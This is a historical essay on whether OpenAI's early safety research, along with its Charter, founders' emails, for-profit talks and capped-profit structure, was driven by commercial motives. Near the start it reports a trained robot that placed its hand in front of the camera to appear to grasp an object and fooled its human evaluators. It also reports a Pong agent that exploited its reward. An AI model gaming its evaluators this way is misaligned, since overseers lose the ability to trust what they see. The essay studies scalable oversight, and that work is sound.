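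Two failures are more interesting for safety. In one experiment, a program with access to the real score replaced the human judge and gave all its feedback at the start of training. A system trained this way to play Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep judging a system as its behaviour changes. In another experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the evaluators, so the researchers added lines to the picture to help them judge depth.

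This was the easiest of the early safety work to imagine in a product. The paper by Christiano and colleagues opens with examples of robots cleaning tables and scrambling eggs, and closes by calling the method a step towards practical applications. In July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, Amodei told an interviewer that most real goals are too complicated to write down, and gave carrying on a conversation and being a good personal assistant as examples (Wiblin 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). So he could already see roughly where the technique would be useful, which is important evidence for the product version of the commercial explanation.

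In the same interview, Wiblin asked whether OpenAI could sell services to pay for computing, and Amodei replied, "I'm not sure you can sell stuff if you're nonprofit." The law did allow nonprofits to sell services, within limits. But his answer suggests that the head of OpenAI's tiny safety team was not designing for a product launch, unless he was hiding such plans. Other people at OpenAI were already discussing a for-profit arm, and DeepMind's owner had plenty of products, so human feedback could have appealed to managers for commercial reasons that the researchers did not share.

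### Debate and iterated amplification

The robot hand that fooled its evaluators shows the main weakness of learning from human preferences, which is that people can only reward what they can judge. If an AI system designs a power station or writes a thousand pages of software, a person who glances at two samples won't be able to tell which one is dangerous. In 2018 OpenAI's researchers proposed two ways to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to evaluate alone.

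In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to win arguments against each other in front of a human judge. In their example, someone asks where to go on vacation, and one debater suggests Alaska while the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who hadn't thought of passports or heard of the expedited service can still follow the argument and decide.

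Debate is meant to let a judge settle a large question by examining one small part of it. Suppose a debater claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The opponent asks how many are below 500 and how many are above. The two answers must add up to 170, so at least one is false. The opponent picks a half with a false count, and they split it again. After about ten rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, and the judge can show that the original claim was false by checking that number.

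Irving and colleagues made this point more generally using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge with limited time can answer only fairly easy questions alone, but can check the answers to some harder ones. By watching perfect debaters, the same judge could in theory settle any question in a much larger class called PSPACE, which includes every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They called this an analogy, since people are not algorithms and real AI systems do not debate perfectly.

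"AI Safety via Debate" centrally claimed that in a debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether this is true depends on people and on the question, and the paper offered little evidence about either. Its one experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a simple program as the judge. The program saw only a few pixels, which two debaters took turns revealing. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. These results are encouraging, but the experiment involved no human judges and no language.

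The theory also had a gap, because the original proposal assumed an honest debater could carry out an exponential number of computing steps, which would quickly become impossible in practice. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) noted this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and designed new rules under which an honest debater wins with far less computing.

Iterated amplification, the second proposal, builds up from easy questions to hard ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple form in which a person answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate the answers they produce together, and the process repeats. For example, a person who can add only two numbers at a time first trains the model to do the same. Given four numbers, the person asks the model for the sum of each pair and adds the two results,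 and the model learns to add all four at once. After nine rounds of doubling, the model can add 1,024 numbers, even though the person never added more than two at a time.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, showed that a model can learn to solve algorithmic problems by building on answers to easier subproblems, without any outside reward. They did not test the method on questions that make oversight hard in real life, such as whether a policy is wise. A person can't always split those questions into pieces that are easy to judge, and a model that learns a mistake in one round of training may carry it into later ones.

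The debate and amplification proposals are the best evidence from the nonprofit years against the product version of the commercial explanation. It is hard to think of anyone who could have bought either one in 2018. Irving and colleagues wrote that dialogue systems were still far from human performance, so there were no AI debaters to sell, and few people had an AI system whose work was too difficult for them to check. If that explanation were right, OpenAI's researchers should have spent the year on something else.

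They are weaker evidence against the broad version of the commercial explanation. Irving and colleagues presented debate as a way to make AI "broadly useful for challenging real-world tasks", and wanted safe systems to be competitive with unsafe ones. A leader who expected OpenAI to sell very capable systems in ten years could have thought this research a sensible investment. Anyone who argues this would have to accept that the return would be a long time coming, and would need some evidence that OpenAI's leaders thought this way about debate in particular.

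Geoffrey Irving kept working on debate after he moved to Google DeepMind, where he wrote the 2023 paper. That he continued under a different employer suggests the idea mattered to him for its own sake. The Australian government also funded work on debate, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with its AI Safety Institute.

### The promises in the Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, a month before the debate paper. The Charter made safety part of OpenAI's declared purpose. In it, OpenAI committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to encouraging other laboratories to adopt the results.

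In the Charter's most unusual clause, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they feared a late race to AGI without time for adequate precautions. They suggested that the promise might typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

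This promise would be very strange for an ordinary company, because its investors would see it stop competing just before the industry's largest prize was won, and then help the winner. If OpenAI's leaders meant it, they were willing to accept an enormous commercial loss for the sake of safety.

But the promise required no sacrifice from OpenAI in 2018 and might never require one. Under the Charter, OpenAI's leaders alone would decide whether a rival was close enough to AGI and whether its values were good enough. The promise could also attract recruits who worried about a race, even if OpenAI never had to honour it. OpenAI's leaders had been discussing a for-profit arm for about a year by then, so we can't assume they wrote the Charter without thinking about investors.

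In another clause, OpenAI warned that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research, though it would share more of its work on safety and policy. OpenAI cited this clause in February 2019 when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2. The clause fits sincere concern and commercial planning about equally well, because publishing less may well be safer when research is dangerous, and it also helps a company protect its trade secrets.

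The Charter also states that OpenAI had to be at the leading edge of AI capabilities to have enough influence on how AGI affects society. Amodei had described the same belief in 2017, saying OpenAI thought that good safety research had to happen at the frontier and that a leading laboratory would be better placed to build safety into the final system. On this view, safety is a reason to build more powerful AI and to raise the money for it. The belief may be correct, but it makes safety motives much harder to tell apart from commercial ambition.

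### Why the researchers said they did it

Amodei's interest in safety began with products that failed. In the interview that Conn published in August 2016, he said he had worked on speech recognition at Baidu and Google, and had seen systems that understood American speakers almost perfectly but did terribly with other accents. He also described how Google's photo software had labelled black people as gorillas. Nobody at Google intended this. The software had been trained on too few pictures of people with dark skin, and it gave no warning that its labels might be wrong.

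He expected the same kind of mistake to matter more as AI systems became more powerful and took control of physical things. He had found Bostrom's warnings about machines smarter than people thought-provoking, but he wanted problems he could test in experiments. In July 2017 he told Wiblin that he saw no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity if people handled safety badly enough, though he thought things would probably turn out well. He compared safety work to installing a fire alarm, which is worth doing even if the building never burns down.

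Amodei also said that he had "no interest in getting rich from AGI", and that if anything his work might speed up AI progress slightly. The first remark was easy to make. The second is more persuasive because it would have worried listeners who followed his interviewer's advice on careers in AI safety.

He made other admissions that also didn't help OpenAI's image. He told Wiblin that many of his colleagues doubted anyone could do useful safety work yet, and that some saw the human-preferences paper as only ordinary machine learning. He conceded that they might be right, and that the work could turn out to be "mostly just ML work" with no bearing on the safety of later systems. Someone using safety purely as advertising would probably have sounded more certain.

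Christiano told Wiblin in October 2018 that he wanted AI systems that try to do what people want. He also wanted the safe version to be almost as cheap and capable as the unsafe one, because otherwise competing developers would be tempted to use the unsafe one. This is a commercial consideration of a sort, but he was concerned about whether other people would use safe methods and wasn't describing a plan for OpenAI to profit from them.

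In a 2023 essay, Christiano explained more fully why he had worked on human feedback. He wrote that in the simplest plausible approaches to alignment, people evaluate what an AI system does and train it to do the things they rate highly. He expected the basic version to fail on harder tasks, and thought researchers should get it working first so they could study the failures and improve on it. He had left OpenAI by then and no longer needed to protect it, but he was answering critics who thought human feedback had helped speed up commercial AI, so he had his own record to defend.

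Christiano's account fits what he published at the time. The human-preferences paper came out in 2017, and the proposals for judging harder tasks followed in 2018. A researcher who cared only about training systems to play games or control robots could have stopped after the first paper. The order of publication is better evidence than the essay, because Christiano could not have changed it afterwards.

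Researchers' accounts of their motives are still only part of the evidence. The researchers gave all these interviews to sympathetic hosts, and the audience included possible recruits. Amodei ended his by inviting applications, and OpenAI closed its post on human preferences with "please join us!" The invitations show that OpenAI used safety research to recruit, at least for its safety team, but not that it did the research for that reason.

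In July 2017 the team that was recruiting consisted of only Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due to start within weeks, at an organisation of about 55 people. When Wiblin estimated that 5% of the staff worked on safety problems, Amodei put the number at three or four people, or roughly 5% to 7%. These are one manager's rough figures from a single month, and they depend a good deal on whom he counted.

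Four people out of 55 is arguably close to the "almost no safety research" that the investor version predicts, and this is a fair objection to treating the early OpenAI as mainly a safety laboratory. But very few machine-learning researchers worked on these problems in 2017, and Amodei said he was looking for more but would not lower OpenAI's hiring standards to find them. The evidence against the investor version is still fairly strong, though weaker than a list of famous papers makes it seem.

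The small numbers also shift the question about motive from why the researchers chose safety work to why OpenAI's leaders hired them and paid for it. Amodei, Christiano and Schulman had written about safety together before OpenAI had a safety team, and Amodei spent part of his time there persuading sceptical colleagues, so conviction explains their own choice quite well. The leaders' reasons are less clear, and the papers and interviews contain little about them.

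### Achiam's challenge to Musk

One episode suggests that concern about safety extended beyond the people who wrote these papers. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam testified that he had challenged Musk over safety at a staff meeting in February 2018. His colleagues gave him a trophy afterwards. Musk denied Achiam's account.

In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Achiam was describing an argument from eight years earlier, and both men had an interest in how the jury saw it. The trophy is better evidence than either man's memory that something happened which the staff thought worth marking, but it can't show who said what.

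If Achiam's account is right, he confronted Musk, one of OpenAI's founders and main donors, in front of the staff, with no investor or customer to impress. That would have taken some nerve, even though Musk left the board that same month and had less power over OpenAI's future than before. The episode would be good evidence of Achiam's conviction and some evidence that his colleagues admired it, but much weaker evidence about the people who decided how OpenAI spent its money.

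## Were commercial motives really absent before 2019?

OpenAI owed no investor a return before March 2019, but its founders were thinking about pay, corporate partners and possible profits long before then. They discussed much of this in emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles these emails. Musk's lawyers and OpenAI each released what helped their own side, so the collection is probably lopsided in places.

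### Pay without shares in OpenAI

In May 2015, before OpenAI had a name, Altman asked Musk whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He suggested that a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, but that the people who built it would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

By June, Altman had thought of a way to pay researchers that created less conflict of interest. Start-up employees usually own shares in their company, so they gain when it sells more. Altman proposed that OpenAI's researchers have a large financial upside that was "uncorrelated to what they build". They would earn a competitive salary from the laboratory and receive equity from Y Combinator, which owned stakes in many young companies. A researcher who held back a dangerous system would then lose little money, since the value of those companies would depend mostly on other things.

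Altman also told Musk in this email that safety "should be a first-class requirement". In November he added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. These messages were private, but Altman was writing to a likely donor who was already worried about AI, which makes them weaker evidence of his own convictions.

Brockman's first offer letters followed Altman's plan. They promised a salary of $175,000, and a separate letter offered 0.25% of each batch of start-ups that Y Combinator funded during the researcher's time there. Officially, this equity was payment for advising Y Combinator. It did not come out of OpenAI Nonprofit's surplus, so the founders presumably considered it consistent with the nondistribution constraint.

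On 20 November 2015, Musk wrote that combining Y Combinator stock with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". He thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. He didn't explain his objection, but a plausible explanation is that people who own shares in hundreds of start-ups have some reason to want AI research that start-ups can use.

Two days later Musk proposed a cash bonus that staff could exchange for shares in Y Combinator or possibly in SpaceX, his rocket company. This had much the same problem, because a researcher's savings could still depend on a company that one of OpenAI's co-chairs ran.

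In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of salaries, with what he had heard about rival offers.

| Person or group | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding team | $275,000, plus Y Combinator stock |
| OpenAI's new recruits | $175,000, plus a bonus of about $125,000 in cash or stock |
| "John", presumably Schulman, as offered by DeepMind | $250,000 |
| Apple's offers to researchers | $550,000 in cash |
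| Ian Goodfellow at Google | $165,000, plus $600,000 in stock |
| Andrew Tulloch at Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Wojciech Zaremba, as offered verbally by Facebook | About $1.25 million |

Most of these people took a large pay cut to join OpenAI, which suggests that money was not their main reason. Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is an exception. His founding-team salary was slightly higher than DeepMind's offer, though Brockman reported that Schulman thought he could have got $300,000 at DeepMind.

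Brockman also estimated that a $125,000 bonus taken as Y Combinator shares might be worth roughly $750,000 when the shares could be sold, about eight years later.

The flat salaries did not last. When Brockman asked whether to match Google's offers, Musk replied "Let's go higher", because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". In 2016 OpenAI paid Goodfellow about $808,000, more than the $765,000 he had been getting at Google. Musk and Altman had described the pay as low compared with what others would offer in drafts of the founding announcement, but within a year this was no longer true for at least one recruit they badly wanted.

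High pay was a good reason to join OpenAI, but not to study safety there, since the emails describe no extra pay for it. Bonuses depended on a performance review, so if pay influenced what anyone worked on, it would have favoured the work managers valued.

### Computing from Microsoft and help for Tesla

OpenAI also dealt with companies that wanted something from it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sent OpenAI's founding announcement to his executives a day after it appeared, according to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's ruling in Musk's lawsuit (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). By March 2016 Microsoft and OpenAI had signed a confidentiality agreement.

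In September 2016 Altman sent Musk a draft deal with Microsoft. OpenAI would pay $10 million for computing with a list price of $60 million over three years. That is $20 million of computing a year at list price, compared with OpenAI's total spending of $11.2 million in 2016. In return, OpenAI would give Microsoft "input" (Altman's word) on what Microsoft deployed in its cloud. OpenAI would also test Microsoft's software, promote it to other developers and join in a press release.

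Musk wrote that the promotion clause made him feel "nauseous". Altman said he had reacted the same way and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop it. Four days later an aide of Musk's reported better terms that required no promotion and let either side leave at any time. Musk accepted, as long as Microsoft did not use OpenAI in its "active messaging". He thought not looking like part of Microsoft's marketing would be worth far more than $50 million.

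The judge wrote that Microsoft gave OpenAI discounted computing in exchange for being named as a sponsor. So in 2016 a large company was already willing to give up tens of millions of dollars, at list prices, partly to be associated with OpenAI. OpenAI's co-chair also thought of OpenAI's reputation as having a price. This supports the broad version of the commercial explanation, at least for the organisation as a whole.

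The Microsoft deal is harder to connect with safety research. The draft covered which computers and software OpenAI would use and left the research topics to OpenAI. A sponsor that wanted to show off its cloud would presumably have preferred experiments that needed a lot of computing, but training a system on human preferences to play an Atari game took about $25 worth.

In early 2017 Musk asked OpenAI to send a team to fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Sutskever, Brockman, Scott Gray and Andrej Karpathy spent "significant time" on it, and Musk then hired Karpathy.

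OpenAI published this account, which makes Musk look bad, while fighting him in court. If it is accurate, a charity lent some of its best people to its co-chair's car company, a clearer commercial use of OpenAI than anything in the Microsoft deal. But none of these four wrote the early papers on human preferences, debate or amplification, so the episode is evidence about Musk's motives much more than the safety team's.

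### The for-profit talks of 2017

The founders became interested in a for-profit company because they wanted more computing power. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, within a month or two. In July he said it needed 5,000, up from 600. He estimated that they would cost up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. The total would have been well over half of what OpenAI spent in 2017, and he expected the cost to grow exponentially.

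On 13 July, a day after this email, Brockman sent the first surviving message about changing OpenAI's structure. He texted Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk, about a meeting with Musk. Musk had said that a nonprofit was definitely the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Sutskever listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among the coming tasks, along with merger talks with Cerebras, an AI chip designer. On 21 July Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017 and become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018.

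In August, an OpenAI system beat leading players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step, and the founders began to negotiate seriously. Zilis's notes from late August mention an initial raise of $200 million to $1 billion and record that Brockman and Sutskever thought the employee share pool was too small. So under the plan the founders were discussing, OpenAI's researchers would probably have become part-owners.

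Musk wanted more than half the equity and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. OpenAI says his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose on 15 September. This is hard to reconcile with Musk's later picture of himself as the defender of a pure charity. According to notes OpenAI published of a call that September, Musk talked about moving from a nonprofit to an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" in the form of some kind of company. His lawyers quoted the part about philanthropy.

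The talks collapsed on 20 September, when Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms could give one man absolute control over AGI, and told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive. They also criticised themselves for letting "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They had not pushed back on control, they said, because they thought their equity was good enough.

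This email is the plainest evidence of a profit motive from OpenAI's charity years. Brockman and Sutskever wrote it voluntarily, and it did not flatter them. They also called their attitude wrong and compared it to that of AI experts who ignore safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. Money tempted them, and they thought it had made them careless about a danger they took seriously. A historian who cites the email as evidence of the temptation should also cite their criticism of it.

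Musk answered nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to stay. He did not want to provide "free funding for you to create a startup". The next morning Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

### Brockman's journal

During the lawsuit, Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes. In September 2017, while weighing Musk's terms, Brockman wrote: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting them would ruin "the economics" and the founders' ability to choose. In November, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that they had been thinking of switching to a for-profit.

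The two sides have argued most about the entry for 6 November. After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp". He meant a public benefit corporation, a company that can pay its investors but commits to a stated public purpose. Further on, he wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also imagined Musk's side of a future quarrel, writing that "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end".

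Musk's lawyers read this as proof of a secret plan, because Brockman and Altman had assured Musk in September that they wanted to stay a nonprofit, and here Brockman admitted that they wanted something else. After the judge let the case go to trial, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said there was substantial evidence that OpenAI's leaders had made "knowingly false assurances" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026).

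OpenAI published more of the entry in January 2026, and the extra lines change how some of it reads. In the same notes, Sutskever said his preferences were "not set in stone" and that he could be happy in the nonprofit world. Musk wanted to absorb OpenAI into Tesla, and Brockman wrote that they would have preferred the b-corp "but we prefer the non-profit to tesla".

Just after the line about a lie, Brockman wrote that they should instead tell Musk "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". According to OpenAI, Musk was asking the two men to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for a time and signing a promise not to poach staff. On this account, Brockman was explaining why they should not make a commitment they might break, and they never made it.

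OpenAI's reading of the sentence about the lie is the more natural one. Brockman wrote that he couldn't say something because it would be a lie, which on its face means he was deciding not to say it. His sentence about Musk's story "correctly" being that they weren't honest is harder to explain away. The date is also harder to explain away, because Zilis had told Musk in September that Brockman and Sutskever would like to continue with the nonprofit structure, and they had apparently not corrected that. OpenAI says, however, that they shared their preference for a b-corp with Musk and his staff. Brockman also wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Sixteen months later OpenAI had a for-profit arm without Musk, though OpenAI Nonprofit controlled it.

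Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled in January 2026 that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he intended to deceive Musk, and left the question to a jury. At that stage of a case, a judge has to draw every reasonable inference in favour of the side that wants a trial, which was Musk's. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World fairly took the ruling to mean that the notes are open to several interpretations, some of them perhaps innocent. It is therefore a mistake to cite the ruling as a finding of fraud.

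Brockman has since conceded under oath that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive that "definitely mattered" to him, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition*. At the trial he put his stake in OpenAI at almost $30 billion, Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). He also told the jury that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to Yuan (2026), in *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*. That denial served his interests, so it deserves less weight than his admission about wanting to become a billionaire, which went against them.

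Brockman and Sutskever preferred a for-profit company in November 2017, and OpenAI agrees that they did. This is true whether or not Brockman misled Musk, so the dispute over deception hardly matters to a historian of safety research. Given the evidence now public, nobody can defend the claim that OpenAI had no commercial plans during its charity years.

### The coin offering and the "moral high ground"

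In January 2018 OpenAI's leaders considered an initial coin offering, a public sale of newly created digital tokens. OpenAI says it aimed to raise $10 billion, that the plan involved a for-profit subsidiary, and that Musk at first agreed. Zilis later described the offering as a sort of "instrument to purchase compute in advance", apparently meaning that buyers would be paying for future computing. By the end of the month Musk had turned against the idea because he thought OpenAI would lose its credibility, and Brockman replied that the others had been coming to the same view.

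In that reply, on 31 January, Brockman set out how OpenAI should grow. He said the people OpenAI had spoken to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. He wrote that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground". The steps he listed for keeping it included trying its best to remain a nonprofit and putting "increasing effort into the safety/control problem", in contrast to the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions.

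Of all the emails, this one comes closest to proving the broad version of the commercial explanation. A founder who was planning a huge expansion named safety research as a way to protect OpenAI's reputation, which he called its most useful tool. But he gave another reason straight afterwards: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He was also writing to Musk, who cared about safety and was close to leaving, so he had reason to stress safety. OpenAI had already been doing safety research for well over a year, so the email can help explain why its leaders wanted more of it in 2018, but not why they started.

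Brockman also told Musk that OpenAI was on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years. Amodei, who ran the safety team, had said six months earlier that many of his colleagues doubted anyone could do useful safety work yet. Brockman's statement sounds much more like a fundraising pitch than Amodei's does.

The capped-profit idea came after the coin offering. On 25 March 2018 Zilis told Musk that Altman was working on a way for four or five large companies to invest, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. A week later Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter, which included a line about needing "to marshal substantial resources" and a promise to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. Altman was designing an investment at the time, which suggests that these sentences were not just boilerplate.

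That March Altman also told Microsoft about a plan to launch a commercial venture selling hardware and services for training AI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". In its court motion, OpenAI (2025) dated the decision to create a for-profit subsidiary to 2018, and in August of that year Altman sent Musk draft terms for OpenAI LP. OpenAI's leaders were therefore preparing for investors during roughly the last year of the charity period.

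### Who else knew?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns four founders and their go-between. If no one else knew about the plans, they could have influenced what the safety researchers chose to study only through orders from above. But two of the emails suggest that the researchers knew something about the plans.

On 22 September 2017 Zilis told Musk that Altman disliked how much Brockman and Sutskever kept "the whole team in the loop" about the negotiations. She added that almost everyone had heard by then that the for-profit structure was not happening. Her account of Altman's complaint is second-hand, and she names no safety researcher. But OpenAI had only about 55 employees that summer, so it would be surprising if Amodei and Christiano had missed the news.

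In the other email, dated 21 January 2018, Altman wrote that he had spoken to "some of the safety team" about the coin offering and that they had "a lot of concerns", including possible unintended future effects. He planned to tell the rest of the staff the next day. So at least some safety researchers knew about a plan to raise billions before most of their colleagues did, and they objected to it.

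Neither email shows that the safety researchers expected a conversion before it happened. In September they heard that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and the coin offering was abandoned within days of their hearing about it. In July 2017, Amodei told his interviewer, Wiblin, that he wasn't sure a nonprofit could sell things. The founders were already designing a for-profit by then, so either he had not heard about it or he was being discreet.

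The safest course is to use the founders' dates and assume that the researchers could have known about the plans. The period with no documented for-profit plans then ends in mid-July 2017, or in early 2017 if we use OpenAI's later account of when its leaders realized they would need billions of dollars.

| Safety work | Published | What the founders were planning |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | June 2016 | To remain a nonprofit |
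| The boat-race example | December 2016 | To remain a nonprofit |
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | To buy far more computing; a for-profit appears in their messages a month later |
| *Inverse Reward Design* | November 2017 | Undecided, with Brockman and Sutskever leaning towards a for-profit |
| Debate | May 2018 | To take investment with capped returns |
| Iterated amplification | October 2018 | To create OpenAI LP, whose terms Altman had already drafted |

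OpenAI's researchers were already exploring human feedback in December 2016, earlier than the publication dates suggest. Work on learning from human preferences therefore at least began in the period free of commercial motives, by either way of dating that period.

The safety research from before OpenAI's leaders began seeking investors has the most obvious use in products. Debate and iterated amplification, which nobody could have sold, both came out while the leaders were seeking investors. No single paper is therefore good evidence against both commercial explanations, that the research was meant to attract investors and that it was meant to help build products.

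Still, the later papers are better evidence than their dates suggest. In 2018 OpenAI's leaders were considering businesses in AI hardware and, for a few weeks, prepaid computing, and a method for judging arguments between two AI systems would not have helped to sell either. It's also not obvious that the method would have attracted investors. Zilis reported that the large companies interested in the capped investment seemed willing to join "just for access reasons", which presumably meant they wanted early use of whatever OpenAI built. If so, Altman did not need safety research to attract them.

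### Founders' hopes and researchers' choices

Even without investors, OpenAI's leaders had self-interested reasons to make its research look good, including recruitment. In January 2016 Sutskever told Musk, Altman and Brockman that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", but that it was "totally OK to not share the science" as AI came closer. If openness, a founding principle, was partly a recruiting tool, safety research could have been one too. The founders also wanted to please donors. Altman told Zilis that "Holden", presumably Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, was "irked" by the for-profit plan and might offer substantially more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. A charity that depends on such a donor has a financial reason to employ safety researchers, though in this case the possible donation was also a reason not to take on investors.

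None of this explains very well why individual researchers chose the problems they did. Suppose that in late 2017 Christiano had hoped to own shares in OpenAI one day. His best course would have been to work on whatever would most raise their price. Brockman wrote in his journal that the fundraising landscape would be a "totally diff world" once OpenAI had shown off its robot hand and a team of Dota players. A researcher who wanted to raise the company's value should probably have joined one of those projects, but Christiano worked on amplification.

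The founders' planning emails support the same conclusion. In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best AI results each year, more chips, more staff and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. The list did not include safety research. The email was largely about bringing in money, so if he had seen safety research as a way to do that, he would probably have mentioned it there.

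A critic could rightly reply that the founders decided how many safety researchers to hire, whatever those researchers then chose to do. Sutskever's list is fairly good evidence for this. The founders' commercial and competitive ambitions may well help explain why OpenAI had only three or four people working on safety in 2017, when it was planning to buy thousands of chips, but they explain much less well what those people worked on.

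## What did the capped-profit structure change for the people doing safety research?

OpenAI LP gave safety researchers a new employer and a chance to own part of it, and left the same board in charge. In the announcement of 11 March, Brockman and Sutskever gave the need for money as the reason for the change (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI had decided to grow much faster than first planned, and expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. That October, Altman said OpenAI would probably "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised", as Vanian (2019) reported in Fortune. Vanian compared this with the charity United Way, which says it raises $4.6 billion a year.

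OpenAI's leaders thought investors would provide this money and donors would not. In a Stanford talk that STVP (2024) transcribed, a speaker from OpenAI said donors are "quite a bit harder" to convince because they never get their money back. Brockman had told Musk much the same in January 2018.

### The terms of OpenAI LP

In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, and limited partners share in the returns without managing it. OpenAI Nonprofit controlled OpenAI LP as its general partner. The limited partners were the investors and the employees, so a safety researcher with equity had roughly the same legal position as a venture capital firm that had invested.

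OpenAI LP's main legal duty was to advance the Charter's aims. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The paperwork began with this warning in a big purple box. OpenAI also repeated that it would merge with a like-minded rival to avoid a race, even if investors then received nothing.

OpenAI Nonprofit's board had eight members in March 2019, three of whom worked at OpenAI. Only a minority of the board, at most three members, could hold stakes in the partnership at one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

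How much this rule helped safety researchers depends on which decisions counted as conflicts. Payouts plainly did, and a proposal to delay a system for six months of testing arguably did too, because it would cost the limited partners money. OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would decide. The rule also covered only people with stakes, so a chief executive who owned nothing could vote on everything. Altman has said publicly that he has no stake, according to Quartz (2026), but he could still have wanted OpenAI to grow quickly for other reasons.

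### How a 100-fold cap works

OpenAI LP capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected later ones to accept lower multiples.

A hypothetical investor puts in $10 million and receives a claim on 1% of everything OpenAI LP ever pays out. The investor's return is capped at 100 times the investment, or $1 billion, and reaches that cap only when total payouts come to $100 billion.

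| Total payouts by OpenAI LP | Capped investor receives | Ordinary 1% shareholder would receive | Capped investor's share of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 1 cent |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million | 1 cent |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $300 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion | Nothing |

Up to $100 billion, the capped investor has exactly the same reason as an ordinary shareholder to want more profit.

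The cap can still affect how much risk the investor wants OpenAI to take. Suppose OpenAI LP can follow a cautious plan that is certain to pay out $100 billion, or a rushed plan with an even chance of paying out $300 billion or nothing. The ordinary shareholder prefers the rushed plan because it returns $1.5 billion on average, compared with $1 billion from the cautious one. The capped investor would also get $1 billion from the cautious plan, but prefers it because the cap reduces the average return from the rushed plan to $500 million.

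If all the payouts were a tenth as large, caution would pay out $10 billion, and rushing would have an even chance of paying out $30 billion or nothing. Both investors could expect $100 million from caution and $150 million from rushing, so both would want to rush. The cap would make no difference because even the best outcome would be far below it.

A 100-fold cap therefore gave investors less reason to gamble on the enormous profits that AGI might bring, the gamble that worried OpenAI's safety researchers most. It did not reduce investors' incentive to rush an ordinary product. A lower cap would have done more. With a 10-fold cap, the investor in the example would prefer caution in the smaller case as well. TechCrunch suggested in March 2019 that a 10-fold or 20-fold cap might have achieved many of the same goals.

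### A safety researcher before and after

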